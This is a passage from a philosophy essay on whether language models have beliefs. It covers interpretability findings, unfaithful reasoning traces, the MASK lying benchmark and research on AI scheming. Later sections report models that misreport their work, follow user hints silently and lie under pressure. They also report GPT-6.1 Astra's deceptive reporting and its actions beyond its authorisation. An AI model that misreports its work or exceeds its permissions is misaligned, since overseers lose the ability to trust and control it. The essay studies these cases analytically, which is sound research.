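Byrne gives interpretivists a reason to care about more than observed behaviour. Suppose you glimpse a rabbit on a walk, show no sign of having noticed it, and soon forget it. You believed there was a rabbit, although nothing you did revealed this. If you had met a hunter a moment later, you would have told him about it. So the interpreter needs to know what you would have done. Byrne objects that real interpreters don't have this knowledge and can't get it from what they observe.

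His objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can save a conversation at any point and continue it in many different ways, which nobody can do with a walk. They still can't try every continuation, so findings about the model's internals help.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as we do with hours on a clock. At first the network got every sum in its training data right and most others wrong. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it could do the new sums as well. The researchers examined the network's internals and found that it had first memorised answers, then developed a general method, and then lost the memorised answers. An interpreter who tested it only on the training sums would have seen perfect answers throughout. The difference between memorising answers and using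 a general method bears on whether the network can add, because we can use it to predict what the network will do with sums it hasn't seen.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activations so that a black piece appeared to be white, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. Othello has four possible opening moves. The researchers also trained a model without any of the games that began with one of those moves, and it played those games equally well, so it would probably also handle positions that nobody has tested.

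Other findings only describe how a system does something. Nanda's network represented numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometry. The Othello model seems to classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" more than as black and white. Neither fact, by itself, should change what we expect the system to do, so for an interpretivist neither counts for or against its having beliefs. The same is true of the fact that a language model produces text one token at a time.

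A finding can predict a model's behaviour but leave the model's attitudes unclear. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations indicated "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the activations for that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

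The philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that states like these amount to intentions, because the word the model didn't choose can keep influencing the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose plans that leave them a good alternative. They may be right, but to find out we would have to see what the model does when its first plan fails.

### Whose beliefs they are

An interpreter also has to know which words come from the same believer. This is usually easy with people, because each speaks from their own body. But suppose Ines's chatbot recommends the first station on Monday and the second on Tuesday, although the prices haven't changed. She may be dealing with one confused believer, two consistent ones, or none.

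Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability is potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write poetry. Or a single agent might have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things that don't always match its beliefs.

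Under the first suggestion, every system will meet Davidson's standard if an interpreter may assign any two conflicting sentences to different agents. The interpreter needs a reason for the division that doesn't depend on the conflict, and a model's architecture can provide one. The same weights serve many conversations at once, and unless the software keeps a record, one conversation can't affect another. Some chatbots also send easy and difficult questions to different models. But if two sentences in the same reply conflict, the architecture doesn't provide a reason to assign them to different agents, because the first sentence is part of the input that produces the second.

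Some beliefs may also belong to the model and others to a single conversation. If a model names Paris as the capital of France in every conversation, we have reason to attribute that belief to the model. A price that Ines typed on Tuesday affects only Tuesday's conversation, so a belief about that price, if there is one, belongs only to that conversation.

Another possibility is that the beliefs belong to a character. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a game in which a model claims to have thought of an object and the user asks questions about it. If the user gives up, the model names an object, but if the user regenerates that answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind all along. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that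 the model is playing the part of someone who has thought of an object.

If researchers found no sign of any particular object in the model's activations before the final answer, this would be evidence that the model hadn't thought of one. It wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs about objects. Similarly, when a novelist writes that her detective suspects the butler, we shouldn't attribute the suspicion to the novelist, but we don't conclude that she has no thoughts of her own.

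### When a stated reason did not produce the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, while another computed that the last digit must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. People usually explain addition this way, but the tracing found a different process.

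The finding counts against the model's account of its method, but not against attributing to it the belief that 36 + 59 = 95. Behaviour alone might not have exposed the error, because both methods give the right total and even their mistakes could look alike. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so does someone whose estimate is ten too low. The finding is somewhat uncertain, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a simplified replacement for the network and reported that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

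In a second case, the model presented a cosine as its reason for an answer, when it had worked the cosine out from the answer. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 themselves. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. (It is about 0.76, which gives 3.) According to the tracing, the model had started from the researchers' answer and divided it by 5 to get 0.8.

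This matters to anyone who agrees with Davidson that reasons are causes. Suppose Ines's agent recommends the second station and writes that it is cheaper. The agent's instructions also mention that the station's owner advertises with the developer. Either consideration would make sense of the recommendation, just as several desires would have made sense of the man's moving his hand. If researchers found that the recommendation depended on the advertising and not on the price, they would have shown that the agent didn't recommend the station because it was cheaper, even if that reason fit everything else the agent printed. So even if the immunity claim held for attributions of belief, it wouldn't hold for explanations of what those beliefs led a system to do.

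Discoveries of this kind could in principle add up to a case against attributing beliefs to a model. If nothing that made sense of the model's outputs ever helped to cause them, the model would be like Block's machine. The cases so far fall well short of that, because when researchers show that a stated reason did not produce an output, they often find another reason that did, such as agreement with the user.

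Researchers can often detect this without examining a model's internals. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often, and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Chalmers cites this study as evidence that a model's written reasoning is often a poor guide to its attitudes, and adds that it probably leaves out a great deal.

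Newer studies have tested models that write long reasoning traces before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints to questions. In cases where the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. They asked models whether one thing was greater than another and then reversed the question. Some models gave the same answer both times, with a plausible argument for each. Arcuschin and colleagues judged 13% of the question pairs unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

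Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't reach the answer without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing on tasks that required them to write out the steps. We should expect this if reasons are causes, because each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. All these models have since been replaced, so the results may not hold for current models.

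People also give reasons that didn't influence their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked which of four identical pairs of stockings they thought was best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nobody concluded from this that the shoppers had no beliefs about the stockings, so a model's sometimes misreporting its reasons isn't evidence that it has no beliefs. It is a good reason not to accept the model's explanations without checking them.

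Chalmers proposes extending a thought log into a *reason log*, which would link one attitude to another whenever the first played a substantial role in producing the second. Such a log would distinguish the reasons a system acted on from those it merely had, a difference that a record of behaviour can leave out.

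## Whether belief attribution is a community's decision

Two researchers could agree on every entry in a model's reason log and still disagree about whether the entries record beliefs. If no experiment would settle their dispute, it may seem that people just have to decide what to say. Davidson's view can seem to support this, since he holds that nobody can attribute a belief without relying on norms.

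### Using norms and making decisions

An interpretivist could hold any of three claims.

- *Use of norms*: people rely on norms when they attribute beliefs.
- *Ideal interpretation*: a system believes that p if and only if a fully informed interpreter who reasoned well would attribute that belief to it.
- *Decision*: a system believes that p if and only if the people around it decide to treat it as believing that p.

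Using norms to judge something doesn't make the answer a matter of decision, as chess shows. People invented the rules that define checkmate, and a spectator has to apply them to see whether a position is checkmate. But a position can be checkmate even if everyone in the hall, including the players, thinks the king can escape. Ines's passenger also uses norms to work out why she drove past the first station, and he can also be wrong. This is why McDowell counts interpretation as finding out how things are.

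The view that people believe what an ideal interpreter would say they believe doesn't imply that a community decides who has beliefs either, because a whole community may lack evidence or reason badly. Many hearing people in Europe once thought that people born deaf couldn't reason. They were wrong, but if the community's decision settled the matter, they would have been right until they changed their minds.

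The decision claim also can't be true of every believer. People need beliefs before they can decide anything, so the claim leads to a regress that Byrne's version of interpretivism avoids. A defender could limit the claim to machines, but would then have to explain why "believes" works differently for them.

Davidson's own view is closest to ideal interpretation. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, reads him as holding that what a person believes depends on how interpreters *ought* to interpret her, and that they ought to interpret her in the way that makes her most intelligible. Curry agrees with Schroeder that Davidson never explains why believers ought to be rational, but thinks Schroeder has overlooked this "ought" for interpreters. Schroeder points out that physicists follow norms of interpretation too. Curry replies that the things physicists study exist whether or not anyone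 interprets them, whereas for Davidson beliefs came into existence with the practice of interpretation. Even if that is right, the people who take part in the practice don't get to choose its results, just as chess players can overlook a checkmate even though checkmate came into existence with chess.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Even an ideal interpreter may be unable to settle some questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea to Quine's work on translation, which Davidson extended to beliefs. As Piers Rawling explains, many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, could respect the principle of charity and account for everything a speaker does.

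Different interpretations can fit the same remark because an interpreter can adjust either what the speaker means or what he believes. In an example of Davidson's from 1974, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, but a yawl's smaller mast is further back. Your companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for boats that you call ketches and have made no mistake. You could usually find out by asking him to draw the boat. Indeterminacy arises if two interpretations fit all the possible evidence equally well.

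Davidson compared such interpretations to temperature scales. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but this doesn't make its freezing point uncertain, because the formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts any reading on one scale to the other. Numbers for desires work the same way. In another of Davidson's examples, if 1, 2 and 3 correctly represent how much someone values three prizes, so do −17, −2 and 13. The second set comes from multiplying the first by 15 and subtracting 32, and on both scales the value of the middle prize is halfway between the other two.

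A community can choose its temperature scale, but that choice doesn't change the facts. A puddle at −1°C is also at 30.2°F, and it is frozen whichever scale is used. Davidson therefore thought that there is a correct answer to whether someone has a certain attitude, whichever scheme the interpreter uses. Following Quine, he called the harmless kind of indeterminacy "weak" and contrasted it with "full" indeterminacy, in which two equally good interpretations really conflict. Dennett accepts that full indeterminacy is possible, because two ways of interpreting a person could predict her behavior equally well for many years and still disagree about a crucial case. He thinks this hardly ever matters in practice. Davidson replied that Dennett had given no reason to believe it.

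The comparison is convincing for desires, where the conversion is exact. It is less convincing for the yawl, because no comparable formula turns "he misjudged the mast" into "he uses the word differently", and only the first interpretation implies that he made a mistake. *Measuring the Mental* defends the comparison but concludes that indeterminacy of meaning rests largely on indeterminacy about rationality itself. If it is unclear how much weight a rational thinker should give to consistency and to evidence, interpreters who agree on all the facts may still weigh the two differently.

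### Curry's priest and deacon

Curry thinks full indeterminacy is real and sometimes matters. In his example, a parishioner goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but says at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her priest and her deacon agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The priest thinks taking part in church life is the surest sign of belief, so he says she believes in the resurrection and needs her faith strengthened. The deacon takes her doubts at face value, says she disbelieves it, and wants to persuade her.

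An interpretivist needs a standard to decide between them. Davidson would ask which interpretation makes the parishioner more intelligible, and Dennett which better predicts what she does. Bruno Mölder, a third interpretivist, would ask which fits the way competent members of their community attribute beliefs. Curry argues that people attribute beliefs for all these purposes and others, such as judging people, influencing them and impressing friends. He also cites evidence that cultures differ in how they teach children to think about beliefs, and that people from different backgrounds often interpret the same behaviour differently.

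This leaves interpretivists with a dilemma.

1. They can deny that any norm of interpretation is part of what makes a belief a belief. An attribution is then true if the person fits the attributor's own model of the belief, which is the pattern of action, thought and feeling that he identifies with it.
2. They can keep constitutive norms but accept several of them. The deacon's attribution might then be true for the purpose of predicting the parishioner's questions, and the priest's for the purpose of uniting the parish.

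On both options, she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest and disbelieves in it relative to the deacon. Curry prefers the first. He compares it to colour. A raspberry may look dull red to him and vivid red to a black bear, without either misperceiving it.

Neither option lets people decide what someone believes. If the parishioner secretly mocked the creed and went to mass only to see her friends, the priest would be wrong by his own model. If the deacon later adopts the priest's model, his earlier statement remains true relative to the model he used then. Curry also expects most people to agree about most beliefs, because teaching, teasing and imitation make their models alike.

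A realist has two good replies. The first is that a variety of purposes doesn't by itself show a variety of facts. Two people may ask the time at the same moment, one to catch a train and the other to embarrass a late guest, but the same answer is correct for both. Curry could answer that no single fact underlies belief attributions in the way the time underlies that answer, but he needs more than the variety of purposes to show this.

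The other reply is that "believes" is a coarse word. Two people can disagree about whether a woman who is 175 centimetres in height is tall, but that doesn't make her height indeterminate. Similarly, the parishioner might have a definite state of mind, such as 55% confidence in the resurrection, or one set of thoughts that favours it and another that doesn't. Curry accepts that the priest and the deacon could agree on a detailed description of her attitude as sceptical but reverent, but he replies that they would still use their general models to classify her, and that the classification affects how they counsel her. That is true, but the detailed description contains everything they need to choose their counsel. So the case shows that sometimes "does she believe it?" has no single answer, but not that the facts about her state of mind are any less definite.

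Curry separates the *attitudes* that people attribute to each other from *cognitive states* of belief, which some scientists posit to explain how minds work. He thinks only attitudes vary between interpreters, and leaves open whether the cognitive states exist. On his view, probes and editing experiments could reveal such states in a language model, but wouldn't show which of two users with different models of belief was right.

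### Usefulness and frameworks

Some writers on language models treat belief attribution as more a matter of choice than Curry does. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue that whether to attribute mental states to a system depends on how useful this is, not on whether the system has them. If we suppose that someone running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus, we can predict that she will wave to the driver. Thinking about what a chatbot "knows" can help a user in the same way, whereas engineers landing a rover on Mars do better with physics. Scientists also want their descriptions to fit with other theories, so van Dijk and colleagues think scientists may reasonably refuse to attribute mental states that ordinary users attribute.

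This account does not distinguish between predictive usefulness and the usefulness of consolation. If supposing that a chatbot believes the shop is closed lets Ines predict its next ten answers, her success is evidence about the chatbot. But van Dijk and colleagues also say that chatbots that imitate dead relatives could be valuable because they console people. A widow may find comfort in supposing that such a program believes her garden is doing well, but her comfort is evidence only about her. An interpretivist should care about predictive usefulness, and nobody can make a supposition useful in that way just by deciding that it is.

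Van Dijk and colleagues also say that mental states are inaccessible from outside, so nobody is in a position to deny outright that another system has them. A realist can reply that people infer many things they can't observe, and that some of these inferences are better than others.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton proposes asking in what sense, and for which purposes, language models take part in language, instead of whether they really speak. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, a model can drop the Louvre and mention the Texan replica of the Eiffel Tower. Leighton thinks this makes the model a participant whose statements others can use, challenge and correct. Whether those statements are also about the world depends, he says, on one's theory of meaning. Theorists who require a speaker's intentions will deny that they are, while those who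 require only the right practice of correction may accept it.

But Leighton denies that a community can make words about something just by treating them as if they were. The community must be *entitled* to treat them that way, which requires that people can challenge a statement publicly, that events can show it to be wrong, and that people withdraw it when it turns out to be wrong. If someone says that the train arrives at three and no train has come by a quarter past, the practice requires the speaker to retract the statement. Leighton also takes it as agreed that language models have no beliefs, so he doesn't treat whether they do as relative to a framework. Interpretivists would deny that this is agreed.

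They could still borrow his method and ask separately whether a model corrects itself, whether its answers fit together, and whether anyone may blame it. A realist can welcome this too, because most of these separate questions have ordinary answers, which leaves less to settle by a framework.

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, argues that whether people take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence is. He starts from Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting contradiction. Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, ordinary users who treat a fluent system as intelligent, from "incredulous" experts who look for abilities such as planning and find them missing.

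He may be right about what matters socially, since people who trust a chatbot will act on its advice whatever it believes. But he doesn't say that being taken for intelligent makes a system intelligent, and he warns that users who attribute knowledge to a model may be wrong. A change in how people talk wouldn't settle the question either, just as Pluto itself didn't change when astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 to exclude it.

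### Two taxi companies with one model

Suppose two taxi companies use identical copies of a model to choose petrol stations. Drivers at the first company say that their copy believes things about prices, ask it for reasons and argue with it. Drivers at the second read their copy's recommendation as they would a price board. If belief attribution is a community's decision, the first company's copy has beliefs and the second's doesn't.

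The first group of drivers may expect the model, if told that the recommended station has run out of diesel, to recommend another and correct its estimate of the journey's cost, while the second may expect it to repeat itself. Anyone can type the message and see who is right. If the model turned out to be reading from a fixed list, the drivers who had credited it with beliefs would probably say they had been mistaken, rather than that it had beliefs until they changed their minds. Drivers who retract the claim in this way were trying to get something right when they made it.

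The drivers may instead expect exactly the same things, but the second group may use "believes" only for creatures that have feelings. Then they disagree about a word, and could settle it by translating, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius.

The hardest case for a realist is a model with mixed behaviour, like the one that used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve problems but flagged the law as false when asked to check a passage for errors. One company might base its belief attributions on what such a model does, and the other on what it outputs when asked directly. Curry's conclusion fits this case well, though both companies can still agree on how the model behaves in each situation.

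How people treat a system can also change it. If the first company's software stores the drivers' corrections, its copy of the model may become more consistent than the other, much as children become better reasoners because adults reason with them. If the model is then a believer, the company will have helped to make it one by training it, not by deciding that it is one. The drivers can still decide whether to hold the model to what it says, because communities institute that kind of standing, as Brandom says of commitments and entitlements.

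### Bills that declare AI systems to lack minds

Several American legislatures have tried to settle related questions by law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), the bill would stop the law from treating any AI system as conscious, self-aware or endowed with "similar traits of living beings". The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* contains a similar clause and would also prevent AI systems from being anyone's spouse. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a bill excluding AI from legal personhood. The bill had passed the state's House by 93 votes to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation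 Week April 24 2026* (2026).

A vote can settle who is a legal person, because the law creates that status. Corporations have it, although nobody thinks they feel pain. Legislators also have a practical reason to deny it to AI systems, whether or not those systems have beliefs. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports a concern that companies could otherwise avoid responsibility for what their systems do.

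Consciousness isn't this kind of status. The Regulatory Review points out that legal definitions of death and intoxication rest on broad scientific agreement, whereas these bills settle by law a question that remains uncertain. When someone asked the Ohio bill's sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered that humans are made in God's image.

None of the clauses mentions belief, though "similar traits" might cover it. If Ohio did pass a law against attributing beliefs to AI, a model would still give the same answers, correct the same mistakes and be just as easy to predict there as in Pennsylvania. The law would change what Ohio's courts may say about the model. Courts already separate what they treat a person as knowing from what the person knows. In many places, the law treats a house buyer as knowing what is in the land register, such as a neighbour's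 right to walk through the garden, even if he never looked at the register and doesn't know about the right.

### What surveys can settle

In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents, who rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 to 100. About two thirds gave a rating above 1, and more frequent users tended to give higher ratings. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found that in 2023 about one in five US adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. The gap isn't surprising, because the surveys used different questions and, in the first, any rating above 1 counted as allowing some possibility of experience.

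Both figures concern experience, and someone could think that a chatbot believes Paris is in France without thinking that it feels anything. They also describe reactions to systems that developers have since replaced. But even a new survey about belief would have limited force. If a community's decision settles whether a model has beliefs, rewording the survey question could change whether it has them. For someone who accepts ideal interpretation, the survey responses are weak evidence, because most respondents haven't tested whether a model's answers fit together. Frequent users have seen more of its answers, but may also have grown fond of it.

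Surveys matter most on Mölder's view, which makes community standards part of what determines who believes what. He asks what competent attributors would say given the public evidence and whether anyone would have a warranted objection, so even on his view a majority doesn't decide the matter. Curry notes that Mölder doesn't specify whether the relevant community is the parishioner's congregation, her diocese or everyone who attributes beliefs. A survey useful to Mölder or Curry would describe a system's behaviour in detail, including its failures, and ask people which parts of that behaviour they would count as believing something. It would measure people's standards, but researchers would still have to test the system to find out whether it meets them.

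## Deception and concealed knowledge

Although legislators can settle a model's legal status without finding out what it believes, anyone who accuses a model of deception has to address that question, because the charge is partly about belief.

Suppose Ines's agent reports that it compared the prices at both petrol stations and that the first is cheaper. In fact, the second station's web page never loaded. To call the report deceptive is to make three claims:

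- the agent believed that it hadn't compared the prices;
- it told Ines that it had;
- it meant her to believe this.

All three claims attribute attitudes, including the second, since the agent has to mean something by its words to tell Ines anything. An interpretivist therefore needs a single pattern of reasons that makes sense of all three. Perhaps the agent wants a good rating, believes Ines will give one only for a full comparison, and words its report accordingly. If no such pattern fits the rest of the agent's conduct, the report is more likely to be a mistake.

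In *Deception and Division*, Davidson held that a liar intends to represent herself as believing something she doesn't believe, and to hide this intention from her hearer. She needn't want him to accept what she says, since she may expect him to distrust her and conclude the opposite. On this account, a system without beliefs can't lie, even if it prints falsehoods. A speaker can also deceive without lying. "I visited both stations' websites" might be true, but it would still mislead Ines.

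### When charity gives way

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity begins by assuming that a speaker is sincere and mostly right. Both assumptions can't hold for the agent's report, because either the agent is wrong about what it did a moment ago or the report is insincere. The principle doesn't determine which assumption to drop, so Ines has to look at more of what the agent does.

Suppose she finds ten false reports, and each one overstates the work done. If honest errors were equally likely to overstate or understate it, the chance of this would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. That makes random error a poor explanation, but it doesn't establish deception. Training on people's ratings could have left the agent with a habit of describing jobs as finished, and the agent could sincerely believe those descriptions.

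To tell the two apart, Ines can wait until the agent has finished its work and, just before it reports, tell it whether she will read the log. An optimist would make the same errors either way. If the false claims disappear when she says she will check and return when she says she won't, the reports depend on whether she would find out. The agent must also be keeping track of what it did, or it couldn't correct its report when it expects a check. Deception is then the more rational reading of its conduct, and an interpreter who insisted that the agent was sincere would find it harder to understand.

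Davidson can accept this, because charity applies to a speaker's attitudes as a whole. A liar has to say many true things for her words to have a settled meaning and for anyone to believe her. If the agent printed falsehoods on every subject for no apparent purpose, we would have more reason to doubt our understanding of its words than to call it a liar.

### Separating lies from errors in the MASK benchmark

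A model may give a false answer because it lacks the correct information, so a test of whether its answers are true mostly measures knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that separates lying from inaccuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that someone else believe it, and an inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the truth.

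Each of their 1,500 examples concerns one checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutrally about the same fact three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no belief about the fact, so it can't have lied. Otherwise, they compare its belief with what it wrote under pressure. This is a weak version of the pattern requirement, since it checks only that a few answers agree, while Davidson had in mind a large network of attitudes.

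Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of the examples) and Grok 2 most often (63%), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The honesty score is one minus this rate, which is generous because a model that dodges the question scores as well as one that tells the truth. No model they compared was openly honest more than 46% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

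Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The benchmark therefore seems to separate lying from error, since honesty scores should also have risen with computing power if they only measured knowledge.

The researchers also checked their method in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict on 86.4% of them. They then asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to release it from its role, whether its earlier answer had been truthful. Its replies matched their verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. This second check is weaker evidence than the match rate suggests, because a model that rereads a false press statement can recognise the error even if it took no account of the truth when it wrote the statement.

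The main gap is intent, which Ren and colleagues built into the scenarios but didn't test. A model that writes a false statement for a company may be like a speechwriter who means only to supply what the client asks for, even though the client means to mislead the public. So the benchmark gives good evidence for the first two parts of the charge but much less for the third, intent.

In an appendix, the researchers looked for a motive. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to outcomes such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report, and found that models that valued honesty more lied less often. An interpretivist should welcome this connection between what a model prefers and what it does. But it is a correlation across models, and Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities of this kind didn't predict how hard models worked for an outcome.

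Later researchers have used the benchmark to test ways of making models more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) tests one that changes a model's activations. The paper also points out that one of the six kinds of scenario has no neutral questions, because the prompt supplies the facts. In those cases the verdict depends on assuming that a model believes what its prompt tells it, although Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned claims supplied in their prompts when challenged.

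### Definitions that refer only to behaviour

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues offered a way to define the missing intent. Roughly, on their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the deceiver doesn't believe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) stresses that these definitions refer only to behaviour, and illustrates the definition of intention with a game.

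Suppose a defender is weak one time in ten and strong otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice and then decides whether to attack, which benefits the attacker only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if nobody attacks, and 1 more point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

If a weak defender retreats, the attacker attacks and the defender gets 1 point. If it defends, the attacker assumes it is strong, as most defenders are, and stays away, so the defender gets 2. The weak defender therefore bluffs. To find out why, suppose the attacker will stay away whatever the defender does. A weak defender would then get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so it would retreat. Since it would stop bluffing if it were sure not to be attacked, it bluffs to prevent an attack.

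The same test would work on Ines's agent. If the agent would report the failed page whenever Ines was going to be satisfied either way, then it wrote the false report to satisfy her. In the MASK scenarios, the test would be whether a model still writes the false press statement when it can't mislead anyone, for instance because every reader already knows the truth.

These definitions lose some of what belief ordinarily involves. Whoever models the game chooses what the agents can have beliefs about. The attacker's behaviour doesn't show whether it believes that the defender is strong or only that an attack would fail. The test also takes each agent's goals as given, whereas Ramsey and Davidson's interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. A simple poker program could satisfy the definitions, though it has no other beliefs and couldn't give a reason for anything. These gaps may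 not matter to an engineer who wants to detect bluffing, but for an interpretivist, passing the test is evidence of an intention only if the system's wider behaviour already justifies attributing beliefs to it.

### Lessons from the apes

Some researchers think the evidence for deception in AI systems is weaker than its reputation suggests. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI *scheming* with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's developers don't want it to have.

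A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many scientists were convinced that chimpanzees could learn language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to prove the same thing with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In one of his longest utterances, Nim used 16 signs to do little more than ask for an orange over and over.

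Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in language the results don't support. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model. In another study, models deliberately gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after experimenters told them to, which mainly shows that models follow instructions.

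They also suspect that much of the alarm about these results comes from sinister cover stories. A model sounds dangerous if it wavers between finishing its maths problems and obeying an order to shut down, but not if it wavers between recommending two desserts after similarly conflicting instructions, though the two results may be equivalent. For deception, they ask researchers to show that the model privately keeps an accurate representation of the facts while it misleads someone.

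These are fair demands, and Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. They find it suggestive that models sometimes announce their schemes in their written reasoning, but reply that such reasoning may reflect only part of what produces an answer. They also consider the objection that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on weak evidence, and reply that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change anyone's assessment of the evidence. That is right, but a developer can still take precautions against scheming without claiming to have found it, just as people leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds without concluding that there is probably a fire.

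An interpretivist can also reply that the sceptics' preferred explanation attributes attitudes to the model too, only more innocent ones. Sceptics often say the model was following instructions, but following an instruction, as opposed to merely conforming to it, means acting on an understanding of what someone wants. We should prefer this explanation when it predicts the model's behaviour as well as the scheming explanation does, but parsimony is no reason to keep it when it predicts worse.

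### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had shown more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor (cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

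Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. Her wording is much milder than the headline of Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

The evidence supports some of these descriptions better than others. Testers can show that a model's report was false by comparing it with a log of the model's actions. The model probably had the relevant information, since its input normally includes the record of its actions when it writes the report, though it can overlook something in a long record. It is harder to establish that the model meant to mislead anyone. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions that the model had become better at continuing until a task was complete. Training that rewards finished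 work might also reward work that only appears finished, which would give the model a motive to mislead, but this is conjecture. OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and to reward the correct behaviour in later training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

The problem seems to have continued after the model was cancelled. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the document that OpenAI published with two later models. These models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Calling the obstacles "known" attributes a belief to the models. An omission can deceive Ines as effectively as a lie, but it isn't a lie on Ren and colleagues' definition, and their benchmark would miss it.

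### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

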